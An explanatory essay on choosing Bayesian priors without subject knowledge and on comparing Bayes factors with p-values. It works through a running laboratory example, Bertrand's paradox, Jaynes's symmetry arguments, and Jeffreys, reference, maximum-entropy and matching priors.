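# Choosing Bayesian priors without subject knowledge, and Bayes factors compared with p-values as measures of evidence

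## What are a prior, a Bayes factor and a p-value?

Bayesian statistics draws conclusions from data by using probabilities to express uncertainty about unknown quantities and updating them as data come in. The starting point is the prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns that the analyst fixes before using the data. Frequentist statistics, the source of most tests in scientific papers, uses probability only to describe how often different data would occur if the same procedure were repeated many times, so it needs no prior. To test a hypothesis, frequentists report a p-value, while many Bayesians report a Bayes factor, which compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the data. Some critics of the p-value want to replace it with the Bayes factor. Others object that a Bayes factor is only as good as the prior used to compute it, and that an analyst who knows little about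 the subject has no obvious way to choose one.

### A running example

Suppose a laboratory measures a quantity 100 times and wants to know whether its true value is zero. The readings average 0.2 and scatter around the true value with a known standard deviation of 1.

A model is a set of assumptions about how data arise. Here we assume that the readings are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around a true mean, θ. The mean is the model's parameter, its one unknown. If the scatter of the readings were also unknown, it would be a nuisance parameter, which the model needs but the laboratory isn't asking about.

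The likelihood of a value of θ is the probability of the observed data if θ has that value (strictly, a probability density for continuous measurements). Averages of 100 readings vary around θ with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, called the standard error. An average of 0.2 is most probable if θ = 0.2, and is then about 7.4 times as probable as if θ = 0. It is equally probable if θ = 0.4 or θ = 0, since both values are two standard errors from 0.2. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that the likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the data given that value, not the probability of the value given the data, which the everyday sense of "likelihood" might suggest.

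To get a probability for θ from the data, an analyst needs a prior, which describes θ before seeing the data. The prior might be a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each value of θ and rescaling so that the total probability is 1. This gives the posterior, which here is a normal distribution centred on 0.198 with a standard deviation just under 0.1.

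In the laboratory's own question, the null hypothesis, H0, is that θ equals 0. It is called a point null hypothesis because it specifies one exact value. The alternative, H1, allows every other value, so it is a composite hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, called a hypothesis simple if it completely specifies the probabilities of the data, and composite if it leaves some parameter open. By that definition, even "the mean is zero" is composite when the spread is unknown, because it allows distributions with different spreads.

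### The Bayes factor and the two places where priors enter

The posterior just described cannot settle whether θ is exactly 0, because a continuous distribution gives any single value zero probability, both before and after the data are seen. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist and statistician, avoided this problem by putting half the prior probability on 0 and spreading the other half over a range of other values. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces the idea that a general law deserves some probability of its own to papers that Jeffreys wrote with Dorothy Wrinch between 1919 and 1923. Jeffreys turned the idea into a working test in papers of 1935 and 1936 and in the book *Theory of Probability* (1939). The name "Bayes factor" came later, from the statistician I. J. Good, whose wartime superior Alan Turing had called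 it the "factor".

Bayes' theorem takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities, so that if only two are possible, a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. In the form that Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give it, the theorem reads:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds state how probable the alternative is relative to the null before the data, and the posterior odds state the same after them. The Bayes factor in between is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

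BF10 = p(data | H1) / p(data | H0)

A BF10 above 1 favours the alternative. Its inverse, BF01 = 1/BF10, favours the null when it is above 1. For a point null without nuisance parameters, the marginal likelihood is just the likelihood at θ = 0. For a composite hypothesis, the analyst has to average the likelihood over all the values that the hypothesis allows, weighting each by its prior density π:

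p(data | H1) = ∫ p(data | θ) π(θ | H1) dθ

If both hypotheses are single points, no averaging is necessary and the Bayes factor reduces to a plain likelihood ratio, a measure that Etz and Wagenmakers date to the eighteenth century. <br>

Kass and Raftery also interpret the Bayes factor in terms of forecasts. Each hypothesis forecasts every observation from the ones before it, and a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual observation. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between the two hypotheses' total scores.

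The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked through such a calculation in 1932, three years before Jeffreys's first paper on tests, and Etz and Wagenmakers reproduce it. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12. The proportion of "cross-overs", offspring with a new combination of the two traits, is then 0.5. In the remaining case the genes share a chromosome, and the proportion is about equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Haldane supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings were cross-overs. If the proportion is exactly 0.5, that result has a probability of about 0.000013. Averaged evenly over the range from 0 to 0.5, the probability is about 0.005, some 386 times as large. That ratio is the Bayes factor in favour of a shared chromosome. The prior odds were 11 to 1 against a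 shared chromosome, so the posterior odds are 386/11, or about 35 to 1, in favour of one. The probability that the genes lie on different chromosomes falls from 11/12 to 0.028.

Haldane's calculation used two prior judgements. The odds of 11 to 1 are separate from the Bayes factor, so a reader who prefers even odds can substitute them and get 386 to 1. The even spread from 0 to 0.5 is part of the Bayes factor, and changing it means doing the averaging again. This choice can also decide the result. Had Haldane expected genes on a shared chromosome to cross over at rates below 0.2, the same 160 seedlings would have been overwhelming evidence for different chromosomes. In the running example, widening the prior under H1 can likewise turn a Bayes factor that favours an effect into one that favours no effect. Kass and Raftery call the priors within each hypothesis "necessary" and see both good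 and bad in that. These priors let the analyst bring in other information, but they may be hard to set when there is none.

Jeffreys gave verbal labels to ranges of the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery merged two of his categories and then proposed their own modified scale.

| Evidence against the null | BF10, Jeffreys (simplified) | Evidence against the null | BF10, Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|---|
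| Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3 |
| Substantial | 3.2 to 10 | Positive | 3 to 20 |
| Strong | 10 to 100 | Strong | 20 to 150 |
| Decisive | over 100 | Very strong | over 150 |

These labels are conventions. Jeffreys's boundaries are round steps on a logarithmic scale (3.2 is roughly the square root of 10). A Bayes factor of 15 is "strong" in one column and "positive" in the other. Kass and Raftery describe the categories as rough statements about scientific standards, not as a calibration, and add that the context may call for others. For example, they cite the argument that forensic evidence alone should not be enough to convict unless it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1.

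### The p-value and the error rates of a test

A p-value requires no prior. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions hold. In the running example the average lies 0.2/0.1 = 2.0 standard errors from zero, which statisticians write as z = 2.0. If θ is 0, the probability of an average at least that far from zero, in either direction, is 0.046. Karl Pearson had built tests of this kind earlier, but the p-value became established in science mainly through Fisher's *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), which gives the same figure as "once in 22 trials". Fisher found it "convenient" to draw the line for a significant result at 1 in 20, which corresponds to z = 1.96, so the result in the running example is just significant.

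Because it counts results "at least as extreme" as the observed one, the p-value includes the probability of averages such as 0.25 or −0.3, which the laboratory never saw, whereas the marginal likelihoods in the Bayes factor concern only the data that did occur. The clause about other assumptions matters as much in practice, because a p-value tests the entire model, as Greenland and colleagues stress. It may be small because θ is not 0, but also because someone broke the study protocol, or because the laboratory ran several analyses and reported the most striking one.

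Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true, and looked instead for rules of behaviour that would not be "too often wrong" in the long run. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, and the significance level, α, is the highest rate of these errors that the test is designed to allow. With α = 0.05, the laboratory rejects the null whenever its average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen in 5% of studies over many studies with true nulls. Failing to reject a false null is a Type II error, whose rate depends on the true mean. With 100 readings, the laboratory would fail to reject the null about 48% of the time if the true mean were 0.2, and about 15% of the time if it were 0.3. Neyman and Pearson compared the two errors to convicting an innocent person and acquitting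 a guilty one, and left the balance between them to the investigator.

Researchers choose the significance level when they plan a study and compute the p-value from its results. They commonly compare the p-value with 0.05 and call the finding "statistically significant" if it is lower. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, describe this as combining two distinct ideas that Fisher and Neyman kept separate.

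Misreadings of p-values are common enough that the American Statistical Association took the unusual step of issuing a statement on them, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value of 0.046 already assumes that θ is 0, so it cannot also be the probability that θ is 0. Calculating that probability requires prior odds and a Bayes factor. A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. Four readings with an average of 1.0 and 10,000 readings with an average of 0.02 both give z = 2.0 and p = 0.046. Finally, a large p-value is not evidence that the null hypothesis is true, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better.

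Training only partly prevents these errors. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 80% of methodology instructors got at least one of six questions about a significant result wrong. In another, 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions on whether such a result proves a hypothesis or makes it probable. Some of the questionnaires were unclear, so the exact rates may be unreliable, but people across professions and levels of experience mistook a p-value for the probability of a hypothesis.

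### Two open questions

Haldane could take the prior odds from the number of chromosomes and the prior over cross-over rates from what geneticists knew about inheritance. In the running example, the analyst has not been told what the 100 readings measure but must still decide which values of θ are probable under the alternative. That distribution has to come either from a general rule or from learning about the subject.

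Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, distinguish two aims of inference: judging what the data indicate and choosing an action at a tolerable error rate. Jeffreys developed the Bayes factor for the first aim and Neyman and Pearson developed their tests for the second, while scientists use the p-value for both.

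## Can a probability distribution express knowing nothing?

The oldest general rule for choosing a prior is the principle of indifference, under which an analyst who has no reason to favour any of several possibilities gives them all the same probability. Laplace built his theory of probability on it around 1800, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921. It works well for a die, where there is no reason to favour one face over another, so each gets a probability of 1/6. For a quantity that can take any value in a range, the usual extension is a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length.

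The extension gives conflicting answers because an analyst can describe the same quantity in different ways. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and asked for the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot. Indifference over side length gives 1/2. But each face has an area between 0 and 1 square foot, and a side of 1/2 foot means an area of 1/4 square foot, so indifference over area gives 1/4. Indifference over volume gives 1/8 for the same event. A prior that is uniform over side lengths puts half its probability on the smallest eighth of the range of volumes, which is a definite opinion about volume. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, thinks the hard part is explaining which possibilities are similar enough to deserve equal probability.

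Even if side length is the natural description of a cube, some problems have no natural description. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, gives an example from Richard von Mises. A glass holds a mixture in which the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water does too. Spreading probability evenly over the first ratio gives a 2/3 probability that there is at least as much water as wine, but spreading it evenly over the second gives 1/3. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns one description into the other, so any reason for choosing one is equally a reason for choosing the other.

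### Bertrand's chords and Jaynes's straws

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous puzzle of this kind in the 1880s. What is the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? A chord is longer exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre, so indifference over the midpoint's distance from the centre gives 1/2, and indifference over its position within the circle gives 1/4. Indifference over the angle at which the chord leaves a fixed point on the circumference gives 1/3. Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed.

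The physicist Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, replied that Bertrand's problem has one right answer. He agreed that intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally probable, and proposed applying indifference to whole problems rather than to events. If a problem has a definite solution, that solution cannot depend on anything the problem leaves unspecified. He pictured the chords as long straws tossed onto a circle, and noted that Bertrand had not specified the observer's line of sight, the size of the circle or its exact position.

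Each omission restricts the answer. The observer's direction cannot matter, so the density of midpoints depends only on their distance r from the centre. The size of the circle cannot matter either, so the probability that a midpoint lies within r of the centre of a circle of radius R must be (r/R)^q, with q positive. That eliminates the answer 1/3 but leaves both 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2). One straw can also cross two slightly displaced circles, and the rule for midpoints must hold for both. Only q = 1 works, so the answer is 1/2.

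Jaynes and his colleague Charles Tyler then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely. As Jaynes explained, any other distribution would have to differ from one circle to the next, and a person who cannot reliably hit a given circle certainly cannot produce different patterns of chords on neighbouring ones.

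Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, accepts the calculation for straws but denies that it solves Bertrand's problem. He derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries of rotation, scale and position by varying how the chords are selected. Moving the circle does not move Jaynes's straws. But if each chord is drawn by picking a point on the circumference and then a direction, the chords move with the circle, and requiring that position not matter gives a different equation. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015) describes another of Drory's procedures, in which the thrower impales each straw on a dart and throws the dart. If the dart is equally likely to land anywhere in the circle and the straw then points in a random direction, the chord is longer than the side of the inscribed triangle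 with a probability of about 0.61, which matches none of Bertrand's answers.

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel explains why this keeps happening. An analyst can count finitely many possibilities, but a continuum requires a measure, a rule for how large each set of possibilities is, before "equally large sets get equal probability" means anything. Lengths and areas come with a familiar measure, but the set of all chords doesn't, and each way of matching chords to points or angles brings in its own. Shackel concludes that Jaynes answered a restricted version of the question. That seems right, although the restricted version is a real problem, and Jaynes correctly predicted its outcome from his knowledge of how unskilled people toss straws.

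### Deriving a prior from symmetry

Jaynes used the same reasoning to derive priors from transformation groups. A transformation group is a set of changes, such as all shifts of the zero point or all changes of unit, in which any two changes combine into another change in the set and any change can be undone. The analyst identifies the changes that would turn the problem into an equivalent one, then looks for a prior that has the same form after all of them.

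Take the laboratory with 100 readings and an unknown mean θ. A second laboratory records the same readings on a scale whose zero lies elsewhere, so that every number is larger by b and its unknown mean is θ + b. Call the first laboratory's prior density f and the second's g. Both describe the same quantity, so whatever the laboratories know,

g(θ + b) = f(θ)

If the two laboratories are also equally ignorant, they face the same problem and should use the same function, so g = f. Then

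f(θ + b) = f(θ) for every b

and only a constant satisfies that. A parameter that shifts along with the data in this way is a location parameter, and its "ignorance" prior is flat over the whole line. Its total probability is infinite, which makes it an improper prior, but the posterior is still an ordinary distribution. In the running example it is a normal distribution centred on 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, almost the same as the posterior from the earlier prior.

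The prior is different for a scale parameter, which stretches when the units change. Examples are the spread of a set of measurements or the typical duration t of a process. If the second laboratory uses units that multiply every duration by q, then intervals stretch by q as well and the densities must satisfy

q g(qt) = f(t)

Setting g = f gives q f(qt) = f(t) for every positive q, and the solution is f(t) = constant/t. This prior is also improper, and it gives the range from 1 to 10 seconds the same weight as the range from 10 to 100. Jeffreys had already recommended it for somewhat different reasons.

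### Knowing which symmetries hold

The first equation in each derivation only applies a change of variables. The rest depends on setting g equal to f, which is a claim about what the analyst knows. For a weight or a reaction time, a large enough shift produces impossible negative values, so the symmetry fails for an analyst who knows what the numbers measure. The symmetry is doubtful even in the running example, because the laboratory asks whether θ is exactly 0, and someone who gives that value special attention cannot regard a problem with a shifted zero as the same problem.

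Norton finds a smaller gap in the scale argument. If one observer measures in minutes and another in seconds, both know that the second will get numbers 60 times as large, so their states of knowledge are not strictly the same. An objectivist can fairly answer that this difference is harmless. Norton's other objection is harder to dismiss because it uses only symmetric relabellings, like swapping water and wine, where applying the same relabelling twice restores the original.

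Suppose an analyst knows only that x lies between 0 and 1. Replacing x by 1 − x gives an equivalent problem, so x must be as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. Replacing x by 1 − √(2x − x²) also gives an equivalent problem. This replacement sends the values below 0.5 to the values above 0.134, so those two ranges must also have the same probability. The range above 0.134 is therefore exactly as probable as the range above 0.5, which means that the probability of a value between 0.134 and 0.5 is zero. By the same argument with other starting points, every part of the range has zero probability, so no distribution has both symmetries.

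Most analysts would dismiss the second relabelling as contrived, but they need some idea of what x is to do so. In 1973 Jaynes conceded of the wine-and-water problem that "so many things are left unspecified that the invariance group is too large", and he called not knowing how to formulate problems properly a major weakness of statistical practice. As Norton notes, this admission is missing from the version in Jaynes's last book, which instead treats "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a problem until someone specifies which operations leave the problem unchanged. Norton thinks this is circular. It can also be read as a sensible retreat, in which the method turns knowledge of a problem's structure into a prior and no longer claims to start from complete ignorance.

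### Does the same information fix the same probabilities?

The method rests on the view that rational people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism* (Bandyopadhyay and Brittan, 2010) groups Jaynes with the philosophers Roger Rosenkrantz and Jon Williamson as "strong" objectivists. Jaynes imagined a reasoning robot that must assign the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same. Rosenkrantz required any two reasonable people with the same relevant data to agree, and Williamson held that an agent's background knowledge leaves only one rational value for each probability. This view is attractive because it would make scientific conclusions depend on the evidence and not on who assessed it.

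Williamson's version gives knowledge priority over indifference. If we know only that one of three ships has sunk, each has a probability of 1/3 of being the lost one, but knowing that one of them was old and in bad repair overrides the equal division. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan object that nobody has explained "same background information" without begging the question. For example, suppose that two analysts read the same description of the cube factory, and one thinks in side lengths and the other in volumes. Either they have the same information and it has not determined their probabilities, or a habit of description counts as information, in which case hardly any two people have the same information.

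The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, replying to Rosenkrantz in 1979, argued that objectivist rules can also conflict with Bayesian updating. A laboratory that measures a cube's edge with a ruler, with normally distributed errors, will treat the edge as a location parameter and use a flat prior over edge length. A second laboratory that fills the same cube with liquid, and makes normally distributed errors in the volume, will use a flat prior over volume, which is equivalent to a prior proportional to s² over edge length s, though it knows no more about the cube than the first. A laboratory that uses both instruments will get different posteriors depending on which measurement it uses to set the prior, even though the order of the data should make no difference under Bayes' theorem.

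In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior that avoids choosing among physical descriptions. It applies to sequences of data, such as strings of 0s and 1s, and gives each program that could generate the sequence a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. If any computable probability law generates the data, the expected squared differences between the prior's predictions and the law's probabilities, added up over an infinite sequence, stay below a finite bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for the law. But program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the weights by at most a constant factor, which becomes irrelevant in the long run but can matter greatly for short sequences. The factor is 2 to the power of the length of a program that translates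 between the languages, so a 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10^30, and a suitably odd language can favour almost any prediction for the next few observations. Also, no program can compute the prior exactly.

Subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage gave up the demand for a single correct prior. They require only coherence, meaning that a person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. The classic argument for coherence is that incoherent beliefs can lead someone to accept bets that are sure to lose money. For example, someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A coherent person may answer 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or any other probability about the cube, depending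 on their beliefs about factories.

This removes the paradoxes, but two scientists with the same data can then reach different conclusions. A common reply cites theorems showing that people who agree on what is impossible will converge as evidence accumulates. *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism* (Sprenger, 2017) defends the subjective view but rejects this reply, because the theorems concern infinite amounts of data and set no limit on how long agreement may take. It argues instead that stating a prior exposes judgements that other methods also need. For instance, critics of Daryl Bem's experiments on precognition insisted on a two-sided test where Bem had used a one-sided one, and the choice affected whether the results were significant. This is a good defence of priors that somebody has reasons for, but it gives little help to an analyst with no opinion about θ, since coherence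 permits nearly every prior without recommending any. The objective and subjective camps are closer in practice. *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?* (Kadane, 2006) points out that James Berger, who argues for objective methods, calls subjective analysis "indispensable".

### Ignorance without a single prior

Norton, who elsewhere argues that inductive inferences depend on facts about their subject, draws a more radical conclusion from the paradoxes. He keeps the principle of indifference but rejects the assumption that a probability distribution can represent ignorance. In an example from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Indifference among the three gives France a probability of 1/3, but indifference between France and the British Isles gives it 1/2. Norton answers that someone who knows nothing should believe "France", "Ireland" and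 "France or Ireland" to the same degree. Probabilities cannot behave like this, because "France" and "Ireland" are mutually exclusive, so the probability of "France or Ireland" is the sum of their separate probabilities.

He supports this with a story about two code books for numbered messages. Message 6 means "sea" in one book and "not sea" in the other. Someone who knows nothing about the sea should have the same confidence in message 6 whichever book is in use, and so should believe a statement and its denial equally. Applying the same reasoning to every statement that could be either true or false gives them all the same degree of belief. This state is a convincing description of ignorance, but it cannot serve as a prior. Norton accepts that Bayesian updating does not work on it, so an analyst who started there could not use Bayes' theorem to learn from the 100 readings.

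Imprecise probability is an attempt to keep both ignorance and updating. The analyst holds a set of priors and updates each of them by Bayes' theorem. If their probabilities for an event range from 0 to 1, the analyst has no opinion about it. Norton objects that this imitates ignorance with distributions that still add up like probabilities, but there is a more practical cost. Consider a coin of unknown bias and priors that act like imaginary earlier tosses, with a heads and b tails. After n real tosses with h heads, such a prior gives the next toss a probability of heads of

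(a + h) / (a + b + n)

After ten heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 11/12 under the uniform prior, a = b = 1. With a = 1 and b = 1,000,000, it is about 0.00001. If the set contains every positive a and b, the probabilities range from 0 to 1 before the first toss and still do after ten heads or a million heads, so the analyst never learns anything about the next toss.

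The statistician Peter Walley avoided this by fixing the total number of imaginary tosses. If a + b = 2, the range for the probability of heads on the next toss still starts at 0 to 1, but after ten heads in a row it narrows to between 0.83 and 1. The analyst has to choose the total, and so decides in advance how fast to learn. The set also still builds in an assumption, because every prior in it gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two tosses will match.

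## Which rules produce a default prior, and when do they work?

Jeffreys at first believed that a body of evidence justifies only one probability, and he wrote in 1931 that anyone who assigned a different one was "simply wrong". By 1955 he thought that several ways of choosing a prior might be equally good, in which case scientists could settle on one by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman trace this change in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996) and find that most later work has followed the second view. Under that view, a default prior, which comes from a general rule and not from knowledge of the case, has to give good answers but doesn't have to describe ignorance.

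### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys published his general rule in 1946. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an observation x can distinguish a parameter value from its close neighbours:

I(θ) = E[ (d log p(x | θ) / dθ)² ]

Here E stands for an average over all the data that might occur if θ were the true value. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of this quantity:

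π(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

The square root makes the prior independent of how the analyst describes the parameter. Suppose a second analyst works with φ, a smooth one-to-one function of θ. By the chain rule, the derivative of log p with respect to φ is the derivative with respect to θ times dθ/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives

I(φ) = I(θ) (dθ/dφ)², so √I(φ) = √I(θ) |dθ/dφ|

The first analyst also gets the last expression by rewriting the density √I(θ) in terms of φ, so the two analysts have the same prior. In the running example, I(θ) is the same for every θ, so the rule gives a flat prior. For an unknown standard deviation σ, it gives 1/σ. Jaynes's symmetry arguments lead to the same two priors.

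The rule does not settle the cube factory puzzle, because it needs a model of some data. Seidenfeld's two laboratories, one measuring with a ruler and the other with liquid, would still use conflicting priors, since the prior now depends on the instrument instead of on how the cube is described.

### Reference priors

In 1979 the Spanish statistician José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that leaves the most to learn from the data. The information gained from data x is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, an average of the logarithm of their ratio:

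∫ π(θ | x) log[ π(θ | x) / π(θ) ] dθ

Averaging this over the data that the analyst expects gives the expected gain. A prior concentrated on a single value has an expected gain of zero, since no data can change it. The obvious next step, maximising the gain for the planned sample, usually produces a prior that puts all its probability on a few isolated values. Bernardo avoided this by imagining endless repetitions of the experiment. For one parameter in a well-behaved model, the expected gain from a large number n of observations is approximately

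½ log(n / 2πe) + ∫ π(θ) log[ √I(θ) / π(θ) ] dθ

where the first π is the number 3.14. Only the second term depends on the prior, and it is largest when π(θ) is proportional to √I(θ). Bernardo's method thus gives Jeffreys's prior again, with a better reason for using it.

The method also works in some models where Jeffreys's rule does not apply. Berger, Bernardo and Sun's handbook chapter *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* gives the example of measurements spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. The Fisher information is undefined for this model, but the reference prior is 1/θ. If the largest of ten measurements is 8, the posterior gives a 95% probability that θ lies between 8 and 10.8. Intervals calculated this way contain the true maximum in exactly 95% of repeated experiments.

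The two approaches give different priors when there are several parameters. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of n objects twice to learn the variance σ² of its balance's errors. The n weights are nuisance parameters, and each new object adds another. Under Jeffreys's general rule, which for several parameters uses the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, the posterior mean for the variance approaches σ²/2 as n grows, so the laboratory would become ever more certain of a value half the true one. Jeffreys disliked the general rule's results in simpler problems of this type and recommended treating means separately from other parameters. Bernardo's method first finds a prior for the nuisance parameters with σ held fixed, then averages them out and maximises the expected information about σ. This gives a prior proportional to 1/σ, and the posterior mean approaches the true variance.

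The drawback is that one model can have several reference priors, depending on which parameter the analyst cares about. Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, take this as evidence that even objective methods depend on context. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, accepts the dependence and presents reference priors as agreed standards for scientific communication, not as anyone's beliefs. The analyst can compare the reference posterior with one from a personal prior to see how much the personal opinion contributed.

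### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's other method begins with partial knowledge, such as an average. Among all the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, the analyst picks the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. With no constraints the answer is a uniform distribution. If the analyst knows the expected values of some functions g₁, g₂ and so on, it has the form

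pᵢ ∝ exp[ λ₁g₁(i) + λ₂g₂(i) + … ]

with the numbers λ set so that the expected values come out right. For a quantity on the whole line with a known mean and standard deviation, the usual continuous version gives a normal distribution. Maximum entropy has been very successful in image processing and the analysis of spectra.

Seidenfeld found that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayes' theorem. Suppose someone knows only that the expected score of a die is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If the person then learns that the roll was odd, Bayes' theorem gives the faces 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. But treating "odd" as a second constraint and maximising entropy again gives about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47, because the expected score is still fixed at 3.5. A defender can fairly reply that nobody should expect 3.5 after learning that the roll was odd, but the analyst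 then has to decide which constraints still apply after new information arrives. A more basic difficulty is that entropy for continuous quantities is defined only relative to a starting distribution, which Kass and Wasserman judge to be almost as hard to choose as a prior.

### Matching frequentist coverage

A fourth approach judges a prior by how its conclusions would perform over many experiments. A 95% credible interval is a range with a posterior probability of 95%. Its coverage is the proportion of repeated experiments in which such a range would contain the true value, and this may be higher or lower than 95%. A probability-matching prior makes the two figures agree, at least approximately. If θ_α(x) is the value below which the posterior puts probability α, the requirement is

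P( θ ≤ θ_α(x) | θ ) ≈ α for every θ

In the running example the flat prior satisfies this exactly. Its 95% credible interval, from 0.004 to 0.396, is the same as the standard frequentist confidence interval. For most models with one parameter, exact agreement is impossible. Welch and Peers showed in 1963 that the error in coverage shrinks as 1/√n under almost any smooth prior, but as 1/n under Jeffreys's prior. With 100 times as much data, the error therefore falls to about a tenth of its size under most smooth priors and about a hundredth under Jeffreys's. In models with several parameters, matching priors may differ from one parameter to the next, and there may be many for each.

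### A treatment with no successes so far

These arguments support different priors even for a problem as simple as estimating an unknown probability of success p. Bayes favoured the uniform prior, arguing that every number of successes should be equally likely before the trials. For a fixed number of trials, the Fisher information is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], so Jeffreys's prior is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which acts like half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. Haldane's prior adds no imaginary trials and is flat over the logarithm of the odds of success.

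| Prior | Density proportional to | Posterior mean, 0 successes in 10 | 95% upper limit, 0 in 10 | Posterior mean, 300 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 0.083 | 0.238 | 0.3004 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1/√[p(1 − p)] | 0.045 | 0.171 | 0.3002 |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 1/[p(1 − p)] | none | none | 0.3000 |

After ten failures and no successes, the posterior mean under the uniform prior is almost twice as large as under Jeffreys's. Haldane's prior gives no proper posterior here, because it puts infinite weight near p = 0 and needs at least one success and one failure to give a proper posterior. After 300 successes in 1,000 trials, the three means differ by at most 0.0004, which is less than 3% of the posterior standard deviation of 0.0145 and too small to affect most decisions. Because the choice can matter when data are scarce, applied statisticians often try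 several defaults. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026), for example, uses uniform, Jeffreys and reference priors side by side.

### Priors that depend on the experiment

Jeffreys's prior for p also depends on the plan for ending the experiment. One researcher might decide on 10 trials in advance, and another might continue until the third success. If both end up with 3 successes in 10 trials, their likelihoods are proportional to the same function, p³(1 − p)⁷. But the Fisher information averages over data that might have occurred, and the two plans allow different data. For the second plan it is proportional to 1/[p²(1 − p)], so the prior is

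π(p) ∝ p⁻¹ (1 − p)^(−1/2)

The posterior means are 0.318 for the first researcher and 0.286 for the second. Many Bayesians consider this difference a defect, since they hold that a stopping plan should not change the meaning of the same data. When someone combines the two kinds of experiment, the result also depends on which comes first.

Liu (2026), in *Inferential Models*, gives an example with only one experiment. The data are pairs of measurements with known means and variances and an unknown correlation ρ. The sum and the difference of each pair are independent, so an analyst can process either the sums or the differences first. Applying Jeffreys's rule to the sums gives a prior proportional to 1/(1 + ρ), which puts more weight on correlations near −1. Applying it to the differences gives 1/(1 − ρ), which puts more weight on correlations near +1. Applying it to all the data at once gives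 a third prior, √(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²). With a fixed prior, Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior in any order, so the disagreement comes entirely from Jeffreys's rule. Liu concludes that such priors are valuable tools, but that their posteriors should be trusted only when something else, such as good coverage, supports them.

### Many unknowns and few data

Default priors fail most seriously when a model has many parameters. Suppose a laboratory measures 100 quantities once each, with errors of known variance 1, to estimate the sum of the squares of the 100 true means. Let the true sum be 100. A flat prior on each mean gives intervals with exactly the right coverage for any single mean.

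Each squared measurement exceeds the square of its true mean by 1 on average, because of the error variance, so the squared measurements add up to about 200. Subtracting 100 would correct for this excess. But under the flat prior, the posterior for each mean is centred on the measurement with a variance of 1, so the posterior expectation of the squared mean is the squared measurement plus another 1. The posterior for the sum of the squared means is thus centred near 300, with a standard deviation of about 32, and the true value of 100 lies more than six standard deviations below the centre.

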